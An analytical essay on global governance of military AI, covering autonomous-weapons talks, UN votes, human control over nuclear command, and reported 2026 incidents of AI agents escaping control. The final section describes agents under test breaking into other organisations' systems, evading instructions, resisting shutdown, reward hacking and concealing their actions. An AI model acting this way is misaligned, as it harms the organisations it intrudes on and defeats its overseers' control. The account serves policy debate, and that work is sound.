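The CCW's members endorsed 11 guiding principles in 2019. They agreed that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They also agreed that "human-machine interaction" should keep the use of these weapons lawful, but that it could take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life.

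In 2023 the members told the expert group to formulate "elements of an instrument", without saying whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group met for 30 days over three years. Its draft of November 2024 still prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without suitable human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Thirteen months later, a statement that such control "is needed" had replaced the prohibition.

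The last cuts came in the final week, when In den Bosch circulated a draft on Thursday 3 September 2026 without a paragraph against making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that could not comply with the law. He explained that some delegations refused to accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had (the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)). He left the matter for possible future negotiations. Switzerland called what remained a minimum and warned that further deletions would jeopardise the package.

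By the time the group adopted the report, further deletions had removed its references to ethics, the design and development of weapons, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability means that investigators can reconstruct why a weapon struck. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) named Russia and the United States among the states that had insisted on changes. Norway regretted that the report also omitted a requirement that a person authorise any significant change to the mission or the targets.

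Türkiye joined the consensus after recording a long list of reservations. Its delegate said that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. The delegate added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

### The decision of November 2026

Even so, most members wanted to go further. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. Before the CCW's five-yearly review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting negotiations. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners asked for a treaty within a year.

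Russia wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions". The United States said in September that the work would need several years, more sessions and subgroups on legal and technical questions. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that the United States later proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

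*UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News, 2026) reports that Russian procedural objections forced the conference to cancel several formal meetings. The delegates finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Some delegates would not accept the word "negotiate". The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said they had settled on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

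Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Both descriptions are fair. The group must now work on an instrument rather than just its elements, and Washington got neither its five years nor a promise that the result won't be binding. But the consensus rule still applies, so Russia or any other party can refuse a protocol in 2028, as it could have this time.

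Supporters of a treaty could get around this by taking it to the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. A few days later its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. In September 2026 India, South Africa and South Korea warned against moving the talks on autonomous weapons to another forum or dividing them between several. South Africa wants negotiations, but it thinks a treaty should come from the body where the military powers sit.

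### The votes in New York

The General Assembly has voted every year since 2023 on autonomous weapons, and since 2024 on military AI in general.

| Vote | Subject | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 164–5–8 |
| Assembly, December 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 152–4–11 |
| Assembly, December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166–3–15 |
| Assembly, December 2024 | Military AI | 159–2–5 |
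| Assembly, December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 |
| Assembly, December 2025 | Military AI | 167–5–5 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | Autonomous weapons | 163 in favour |

Vote totals have hardly changed, but the resolutions have become more demanding. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. In 2024 it ordered informal talks in New York (Klare, 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*), which officials from 96 countries attended in May 2025 (Human Rights Watch, 2025). By October 2026, the ICRC could cite the resolution as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument.

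Russia has opposed every one of these resolutions. In 2023 it said the text on autonomous weapons sought to undermine the CCW and its expert group, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. India voted with Russia that year but not in 2024, when only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. India still shares part of Russia's objection, and told the September 2026 meeting that states must avoid "parallel mandates".

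The United States changed its position the most, voting for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 and against both in 2025. The 2025 resolution on military AI did little more than arrange informal exchanges in Geneva, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it. The American reversal followed the change of administration and came about ten weeks after Kratsios told the Security Council that Washington rejected centralised international control of AI. The new administration's views probably explain the reversal better than anything in the resolutions. The American position in Geneva on the weapons themselves changed much less.

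### For and against a treaty

Austria argues for clarity. Its delegate warned in September that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. In the drone example, armies could disagree about whether the officer may launch it even if they all sincerely meant to obey the law of war.

Pakistan, which in 2013 became the first state to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, worries that they would make war more likely. A government that can attack without risking its own soldiers has less reason to hesitate, and its neighbour has less time to work out what is happening. This argument would hold even if the weapons never hit a civilian. But it also applies to remotely piloted drones and long-range missiles, so by itself it doesn't show why states should draw the line at autonomy.

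The Holy See objects to the nature of autonomous weapons, so better software would not resolve its objection. Archbishop Paul Gallagher, its foreign minister, told the Security Council in September 2025 that these weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgement, and he asked for an immediate moratorium and a binding treaty. In his statement, printed in Independent Catholic News' *Statement by Archbishop Gallagher at UN Security Council Debate on AI* (2025), he describes technology that replaces human judgement about life and death as crossing "inviolable boundaries". Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, similarly argues that a machine cannot understand the value of a life, and adds that nobody can hold an object to account, as Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'* reported.

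The ICRC's case is more practical. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a machine could attack people without a serious risk of hitting such a soldier. It also expects these weapons to reach police forces and armed groups. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation in Geneva argued that courts need a human in control to know whom to blame for a war crime.

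Opponents, including Russia, answer that existing law is enough. In a March 2026 Reuters report carried by ThePrint, In den Bosch said the other camp sees gaps in accountability because existing law places duties on states and people, not machines. The example of the drone on the country road could fall into such a gap if the officer relied on the software's output and it was wrong.

Some opponents go further and argue that machines could fight more lawfully. Russia told the September meeting that these weapons have big advantages and can reduce harm. Semafor's *UN Secretary-General seeks ban on AI weapons* cites a roboticist who thinks they would tell civilians from combatants better than frightened soldiers do. A young soldier at a checkpoint who is afraid of dying may shoot at a car that fails to slow down, whereas a machine, which has no fear, could wait. But a soldier's mistake is usually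 his own, while a flaw in how drone software recognises ambulances would affect all ten thousand drones running it at once.

Singapore's delegate raised the most awkward objection, that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. Supporters of a treaty usually reply that the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines made the weapon disreputable even though China, Russia and the United States never joined. That reply has become weaker since Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared a Russian attack. Countries next to Russia find it hardest to keep a ban that Russia has not accepted, and autonomous drones are at least as useful to them as mines.

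### The voluntary route

States that don't want a treaty have mostly offered declarations instead. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed, though not China or Russia. The endorsing states say that militaries should review new systems for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators not to trust the machine too readily, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration covers all military AI, so it is broader than anything in the CCW. It calls for a responsible human chain of command but doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

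The United States launched its political declaration on military AI at the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague. Both China and the United States endorsed the summit's separate call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China declined. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, China and the United States both declined, and only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the text, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. The text affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, testing and the exchange of information about national oversight.

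None of that would have forced an army to give up a weapon. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem there as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. The same summits had attracted both powers three years earlier, so a soft text does not guarantee that they will sign it.

### AI that only recommends

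Suppose the officer gets her radio link back. The drone now sends her a picture, a label that reads "military truck, 91%" and a button, and she has eight seconds to press it. The Geneva text would not cover a drone that could strike only after she pressed the button. The chair's description, as Sari (2026) quotes it, covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operating them, and pressing the button is an intervention.

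In den Bosch's reading depends on what a system can do, so a drone with an autonomous mode fits the description even if the army adds an approval button and the crew prefers to approve each strike. But many targeting programs are not part of a weapon. They run on computers at a headquarters, search phone records and drone footage, and produce lists of people or buildings for someone else to bomb. The description does not cover these programs because it requires weapons and technology that work together as one system.

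AI probably has more influence over who dies through target recommendations than through autonomous drones. Yuval Abraham (2024), in +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'*, reported that Israeli intelligence officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person a program marked for attack in Gaza. Israel's military maintains that its analysts check targets independently, but if the officers were right, a human made every decision and those decisions meant very little. The December 2025 draft asked states to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes, but only in autonomous weapons. The bias matters most when a person decides whether to act on a machine's recommendation.

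One reason to leave these programs out of a treaty is that armies use software to plan nearly everything, and covering all of it would make consensus even less likely. Another is that the law of war still applies to the commander who orders the strike. The General Assembly's resolutions on military AI and the summit texts do cover these programs but are voluntary, so the weakest rules apply to the AI that armies already rely on to find people to kill.

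### What evidence would settle it

Part of this dispute is empirical. The claim that machines discriminate better than soldiers could be tested by giving both the same scenes, including buses that had recently carried troops, men raising their hands, decoys and bad weather, and counting the wrongful strikes by each. The tests would have to use software that armies actually use, under jamming, and include rare cases, because a system with an excellent average could still fail every time it encounters an ambulance. If machines did clearly better across such trials, the ICRC's practical case against using them on people would lose much of its force. If they failed to recognize surrendering soldiers, it would be hard to defend leaving the ICRC's proposed ban out of the text.

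A different test would show whether existing law is enough. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has written scenarios of autonomous weapons in realistic operations, each with legal questions. According to UNODA, delegates worked through some of them in four workshops during the last week of the expert talks. Military lawyers from Austria, China, Russia and the United States could answer the same questions separately and publish their answers. If they agreed about the officer and her drone, Russia could reasonably say that a new rule would add little. If they disagreed, Austria could cite their answers as proof that the law is unclear.

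An army could add false targets to a list of recommended ones and record how often officers caught them and how long they looked. An officer who approves nearly all the false targets has little control, regardless of the official procedure.

The best evidence would come from the battlefield logs, video and damage reports that armies already have but rarely share. Outsiders would need records of what the weapon detected, how it classified the object and what a person knew at the time. Traceability was meant to provide these records, but it was dropped from the Geneva text in September.

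No weapons trial could answer the Holy See's objection, because if it is wrong for a machine to decide that someone dies, a lower error rate doesn't make it right. Governments that share this view will want a ban however good the software becomes.

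## Nuclear weapons: where the promise of human control is most specific

Governments have come closer to agreement on human control over nuclear weapons than on what an officer must see before launching a drone. The nuclear question is much narrower, because the use of a nuclear weapon begins with one order, and in each nuclear-armed state only one leader or a few people could give it. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers only one stage of a longer process, and machines already do much of the work at the other stages.

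### From warning to launch

Officers call the whole arrangement nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. If someone fired missiles at the United States, satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines, and software would help identify the missiles and work out where they were going. Officers would look for confirmation from ground radars.

Military advisers would then call the president, explain what was probably happening and how sure they were, and set out the possible responses. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one launched from a submarine near the coast takes less, so the president might have only a few minutes to decide. The president can order a strike without anyone else's consent. Officers would then check the president's identity with a code and send an encrypted message to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers, who would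 authenticate it and launch.

AI could help at every stage of nuclear command and control. It could distinguish a missile launch from a forest fire, compare possible responses, or route an order around a destroyed communications link. It would replace the president only if it decided whether to use nuclear weapons. At the other stages, it would influence or carry out a decision that a person still formally makes.

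### The promises of 2022 and 2024

The United States, Britain and France made the broader promise in July 2022, in a working paper for that year's review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers warning and advice, and "executing" covers transmitting the order and launching the weapons. However, each government can decide which actions are "critical", and "involvement" could mean only that an analyst looks briefly at a screen.

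In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, publicly asked China and Russia to match this promise. That September the Seoul summit's blueprint on military AI, which China declined to endorse, repeated it almost word for word. Two months later, in Lima, Xi agreed to a narrower statement. He and Biden "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never said this before.

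Biden and Xi did not sign anything, but each government published its own summary of the meeting. Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* reported that the Chinese summary also included the affirmation. Like the three-country statement, the affirmation is political and creates no duty under international law, so a later leader could abandon it without withdrawing from any treaty.

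The General Assembly took a third approach in December 2025, when it demanded human control over the whole command system.

| Text | Warning and advice | The decision | Transmission and launch | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | Covered where "critical" | Implied | Covered where "critical" | Political statement |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Political affirmation |
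| General Assembly, 2025 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Recommendation |

The Trump administration has publicly stood by the first of these. On 31 October 2025, in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a French diplomat speaking for all three governments repeated their "long-standing commitment" in almost the same words as in 2022. It is less clear whether the administration also stands by the sentence that Biden agreed with Xi, although the United States and China discussed AI again in 2026. Abandoning that sentence would change little for the United States, because its promise with Britain and France is broader. It could matter more for China, which made its promise jointly with the United States and might feel less bound if the United States stopped repeating it.

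### The other nuclear-armed states

India accepts human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Its delegate said in 2025 that humans would take any such decision. On 19 October 2026 Manish Tewari, a member of India's parliament, told the First Committee that the decision "should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). He also restated India's policy of never using nuclear weapons first and offered to make it part of a multilateral legal arrangement.

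No first use and human control support each other. A country that will only retaliate can wait until a nuclear weapon has exploded, so it has less need for software that saves minutes. China has promised since 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first. But the Pentagon reports that China is developing the ability to fire back on warning of an attack, before the incoming missiles land. If so, China's warning systems will matter much more, and the promise of human control it made with Biden does not cover them.

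Russia has made neither promise, although it accepts human control over AI in general on its own terms. It also inherited Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to retaliate even if a first strike killed its leaders. In most accounts, the leadership had to switch the system on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the links to the high command failed, a small crew in a bunker gained the power to launch.

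Perimeter shows how vague the word "decision" is. If a government replaced Perimeter's crew with software, it could still argue that a human had decided to use nuclear weapons by switching the system on. The officer's decision about her drone raises the same problem, because she also makes it before anyone knows what the machine will hit.

North Korea has come closest to rejecting the principle of human control. Under a law of September 2022, its forces must launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers their command system. This may be an instruction to officers rather than a description of an automated system, but it leaves little room for anyone to judge the situation. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it cannot easily make promises about who would order their use. Pakistan warned the Security Council that AI shortens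 the time for decisions. That warning was about the pressure on whoever decides and did not commit Pakistan to having a person make the decision.

### The General Assembly's demand

Mexico led the work on the UN General Assembly's resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, the Assembly demanded that humans keep "control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons. It suggested that these states voluntarily tell relevant forums how they carry out the policies, without revealing anything that would harm national security.

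The Assembly warned that, in the stages before the decision, AI could distort what leaders know, shorten the time they have to respond, and give misleading outputs because of malfunctions, intruders or biased data. Egypt and Zimbabwe thought the resolution's title too weak because it calls the risks "possible", and they consider them real.

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The UN record lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Five of them have nuclear weapons, and a sixth, Israel, almost certainly does. India abstained, and neither China nor Pakistan voted against. The paragraph on AI's technical weaknesses had less support in a separate vote, with 104 in favour, 7 against and 47 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical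 Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

Britain, France and the United States gave one reason for opposing the resolution: it did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. This does not fully explain their votes, because Australia also wanted more about the benefits but voted in favour, and Japan, which thought the text should balance risks and opportunities, abstained. The resolution's scope was probably not the main obstacle either, because the three governments already promise human control over the actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. They probably also disliked having a majority of states without nuclear weapons tell them to publish their policies and report on them. The United States made a similar objection to a companion resolution on military AI, arguing that trying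 to settle AI's future at the UN would be a "gross violation of national sovereignty" (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*).

Russia's objections were more detailed. According to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in such discussions and treat AI as part of the wider strategic balance. He also called the initiative premature, arguing that states share no definition of AI or human control, so any promise could be interpreted in many ways.

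India made the same point more mildly. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said that states still lacked a common understanding of some concepts, and that AI might improve nuclear command systems. Switzerland, which voted for the resolution, acknowledged that the drafters had neglected the specific difficulties of ensuring human control over nuclear weapons and had confused AI's faults with those of computers in general.

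The argument about definitions is somewhat persuasive for warning systems, where it is hard to say how much an analyst must understand to have any control. It is much weaker for the launch order, because even without an agreed definition of AI, Russia could say that no machine may issue that order.

The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) attributes the resolution's limits to rivalry between the powers, their uneven commitments, and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for 2026, and India raised it again in Tewari's speech that October.

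### The treaty review of 2026

NPT members normally meet every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt their conclusions by consensus. Earlier drafts of the 2026 conference's final document included language on AI in nuclear command and control. Russia alone opposed it, and the final draft left it out, according to InDepthNews (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* reports that the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers also forced out every passage committing them to begin negotiations on disarmament.

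The conference then failed anyway, the third in a row to do so, but not because of AI. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the conference president named a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons as a very important reason. Members also struggled to agree on other parts of the text. The final draft, which they did not adopt, contained nothing on AI in nuclear command.

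Only Russia objected to the language in these drafts. Britain, France and the United States did not resist it, although they had voted against the Assembly's resolution six months earlier. The drafts may have demanded less than the resolution did, or the three may prefer to discuss the subject under a treaty that recognises them as nuclear powers. Either way, they seem to object more to particular texts and forums than to the principle.

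In early December 2026, at the first review conference of the separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, 75 states called on nuclear-armed countries to keep these weapons fully under human control and warned of the dangers of putting AI into command systems. ETV Bharat reported that none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

### Clear, cheap and hard to check

Sullivan defended the 2024 sentence on the day Biden and Xi agreed to it. The Edge Singapore reported that he called it a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start, and said that neither country had been about to hand its nuclear weapons over to AI. The sentence is clearer than anything states have agreed about drones, because a machine that launched a nuclear missile without a human order would plainly break the promise.

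Leaders also give up little by making this promise, because they have their own reasons to keep it. A president who let software order a launch would give up the most important power of the office and could start a war through a programming error. The promise is still useful, because a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has a reason to automate retaliation, as the Soviet Union's interest in Perimeter showed. The promise makes automation harder to justify, particularly in peacetime, when the government has time to think about the consequences.

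As critics say, nobody can verify the promise. States guard their command systems more closely than almost anything else, partly because a description of the software would help an enemy attack it. Engineers could also change the software after inspectors left, as they could with drones. Verification matters less for the decision to use nuclear weapons than for a limit on warheads, because a leader gains little by secretly giving up control.

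Governments do, however, have strong reasons to use more AI in warning systems, because software that interprets satellite data two minutes faster gives a president two more minutes to think. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. The Biden–Xi sentence allows this division of labour.

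*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that many experts, including former military officials, warn that false or corrupted data could "poison" such systems and lead to hasty or misguided launches. A human would still give the order, but in response to a false report of an attack.

The Soviet Union came close to this without AI. On 26 September 1983 its warning computers reported, with high confidence, that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had detected nothing. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had probably caused the satellites' false detections.

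Both sides can cite this case. An AI system that compared the satellite data with the radar data might have detected the contradiction before Petrov did, which is the kind of benefit France and India have in mind. But it might also have combined the data into a single figure, such as a 94% chance of attack, that hid the contradiction from him. Petrov distrusted the computers because he knew the system was new and had flaws. An officer who had seen a warning system be right for ten years would find it much harder to distrust, and a president who had never seen it work would probably have no basis for doubting it.

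The three-country promise addresses this danger in principle, since it covers actions critical to "informing" a decision. The promise would be more effective if the governments said what human control means at that stage. For example, they could promise never to treat an AI assessment as confirmation of an attack unless a person had checked it against data from two different kinds of sensor. Other states could not verify this either, but each government would have good reason to keep the promise, because a false warning would endanger its own population first.

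## The dispute over AI that escapes control: how real the threat is and who should answer it

An AI agent that escapes its operators acts without any order, whereas a nuclear launch still needs a person to give the order, even if a machine has misled that person. Until 2026, governments worried about such escapes could cite little more than laboratory experiments and forecasts.

### The incidents of 2026

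That year, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI also confirmed its agents' part in a May incident at RubyGems, a service where programmers share code. In June, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Anthropic reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' real systems during similar tests.

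Around 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without a person directing the individual steps, according to Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*.

The public learned of these events at very different speeds. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced a few days later that its own models were responsible, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*. Australia's prime minister did not speak about the June intrusion until 23 September.

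OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks to measure how well they could hack, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. The break-in at Hugging Face is therefore weak evidence about the products people use every day, though it is better evidence about the laboratories, where the most capable models run first and few laws apply.

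### What the Scientific Panel concluded

The UN's Scientific Panel had warned of the problem before the attack on Hugging Face. It wrote in a preliminary report that there were "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, according to Rudaw.

On 21 September the Panel issued its first thematic brief, about the OpenAI case. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), co-chair Bengio said that researchers had long feared the combination of three conditions: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said that all three came together in a real system that summer.

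The Panel distinguished this kind of failure from an ordinary mistake. If a navigation app sends a driver down a closed road, a better map fixes the problem. But if a company rewards an agent for its test scores, the agent may learn to look for the answer sheet, which engineers call reward hacking. A more capable agent will find the sheet sooner and hide the cheating better. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the Panel's warning that better planning can strengthen the unwanted behaviour in such cases.

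The Panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. Stronger barriers would address the carelessness but perhaps not the behaviour that training can produce, since an agent that understands a safeguard may plan around it.

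The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, or estimate how likely one is or when it might happen. But it did not treat this uncertainty as reassuring, because stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones. This caution leaves governments without a probability, so they cannot easily weigh the risk against the cost of slowing an industry.

The Panel did not recommend anything either. Its page on the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, presents practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers. Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* nevertheless reported them as proposals to limit the tools an agent can use, record its activity, monitor its behaviour, and build in a way to cut it off when it becomes dangerous. A company could do all of this alone. The Panel's reason for involving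 others was that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

### Careless companies or dangerous agents?

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, drew a different conclusion from the same break-in. "It is humans who are responsible, not the AI," he told CNBC on the day the brief appeared, according to The Blaze's *Bessent blames Sam Altman for OpenAI's rogue tech* (2026). He blamed OpenAI's management, said that laboratories could slow down whenever they wanted, and agreed that companies whose agents break out should face legal consequences.

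Bessent also suspected the companies' motives. He accused them of announcing a danger to the world and then asking the government to shield them from liability for it, which he called "good business for them, bad business for the American people" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). In October he complained about alarmism without solutions (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

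Bessent has a good case on responsibility, but it doesn't settle how dangerous the agents are, because an escape caused by a company's negligence can still do serious harm. The cause does affect the remedy. If careless management let the agents out, lawsuits and better-run companies can prevent the next escape. If the training methods are at fault, even a careful company could lose control of its agents.

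Trump mocked warnings that AI could "kill us all", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. His administration has nevertheless treated some of the danger as real. It proposed to China that the two governments notify each other of AI safety incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar*.

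Some scientists have more precise doubts. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the industry, objected in July to phrases such as "rogue" and "loss of human control". She argued that OpenAI had directed the models to do a task and given them the access to do it, so people were mistaking a faulty reward function (the rule that scores a system's work) for autonomy. John Thickstun of Cornell University called the affair "primarily a public-relations story" in the Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*. He said a company that advertises its product as dangerous also advertises it as powerful and worth investing in.

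Khlaaf's correction is useful because many reports described the agents as if they were people. Legit.ng wrote that some agents chose to "sacrifice" themselves for the group, though nobody has shown that software feels loyalty. But a faulty reward that leads software into other people's computers is close to what the Panel means by a misaligned goal. She and the Panel may disagree more about terminology than about what happened.

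Thickstun's suspicion was reasonable in July, when most of the evidence came from companies. It is less reasonable now that evidence has also come from two sources that were not advertising a model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, has investigated the case independently, and a government has reported an intrusion into its own database.

Delangue, whose company the agents attacked, still considers unequal access to AI the greater danger. He told the Security Council that "more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI", The Indian Express reported. If an escaped agent enters a hospital's network, the hospital is better off with a model good enough to find the intruder and close the security gaps. But the hospital also needs someone who can use the model, and wide access gives attackers the same capabilities. Delangue's argument is strongest for an attack like July's, which the victim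 could detect and contain, and much weaker for an agent that hides well, the case that worries the Panel.

### Is it a threat to the peace?

The Panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security". At the UN, the term refers to states acting together against a threat to any of them, and the Charter gives the Security Council the main responsibility for this.

To impose sanctions or authorise force, the Council would first have to determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace, so in practice it is whatever enough Council members agree to call one.

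The Security Council has applied the term "threat to the peace" to dangers other than military conflict between states, including terrorism and, in September 2014, the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Ebola is the more useful precedent for loss of control over AI, because a virus has no government or intentions behind it. The Council responded by urging states to send help and keep their borders open, rather than by imposing sanctions.

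France's argument in September, that frontier AI spreads dangerous expertise, connects AI to a danger that the Council has already legislated on.

In April 2004 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1540, a few months after the exposure of a network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology. The resolution declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to the peace. It required every state to pass and enforce laws that keep these weapons from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, and to secure dangerous materials and control their export. A committee reviews states' reports on their laws and matches states that need help with those that offer it, but it cannot punish a state that does nothing.

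Anyone who used AI to make a biological weapon would already be breaking the laws that resolution 1540 requires states to pass. A similar resolution on AI could require every state with frontier developers to make those developers test whether their models can help make such weapons, protect the models from theft and report any that escape control. Each state would write its own laws, as Kratsios wants, but would have to pass them.

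The comparison with resolution 1540 is weak. By 2004 most states had renounced chemical and biological weapons in treaties, and the Council extended that prohibition to non-state groups. States have not agreed to prohibit frontier AI, which companies build lawfully and most governments want. India objected in 2004 to the Council taking on the power to legislate for every state. It still has no permanent seat, so it would have the same reason to object to binding Council rules on AI.

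Loss of control could also make it harder for the Security Council to respond. The Center on International Cooperation points out that states designed the Council to deal with identifiable actors and attributable conduct. The victim of an escaped AI agent may not know who or what is responsible. If an agent entered an air-defence network during a crisis, officers might mistake it for the start of an enemy attack. That risk is also a reason for the Council to take up the issue, since it exists to prevent wars that could begin with such a mistake. The European diplomat who had warned of such a war thought the subject fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate", The Straits Times reported.

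A finding under Article 39 could also be dangerous in itself. If the Council declared uncontrolled AI a threat to the peace, a government might cite the declaration to justify bombing a rival's data centre without the Council's permission. The United States and Britain cited earlier Council resolutions to justify invading Iraq in 2003.

According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Dario Amodei told the Council that it should consider these dangers itself and not leave them only to ministries of economics or technology. He has a point that the dangers are serious, but a finding aimed at frontier AI would mainly constrain the United States and China, and either can veto it. The incidents of 2026 are also not known to have killed anyone, so a government that wants to avoid a finding can say that the threat has yet to appear.

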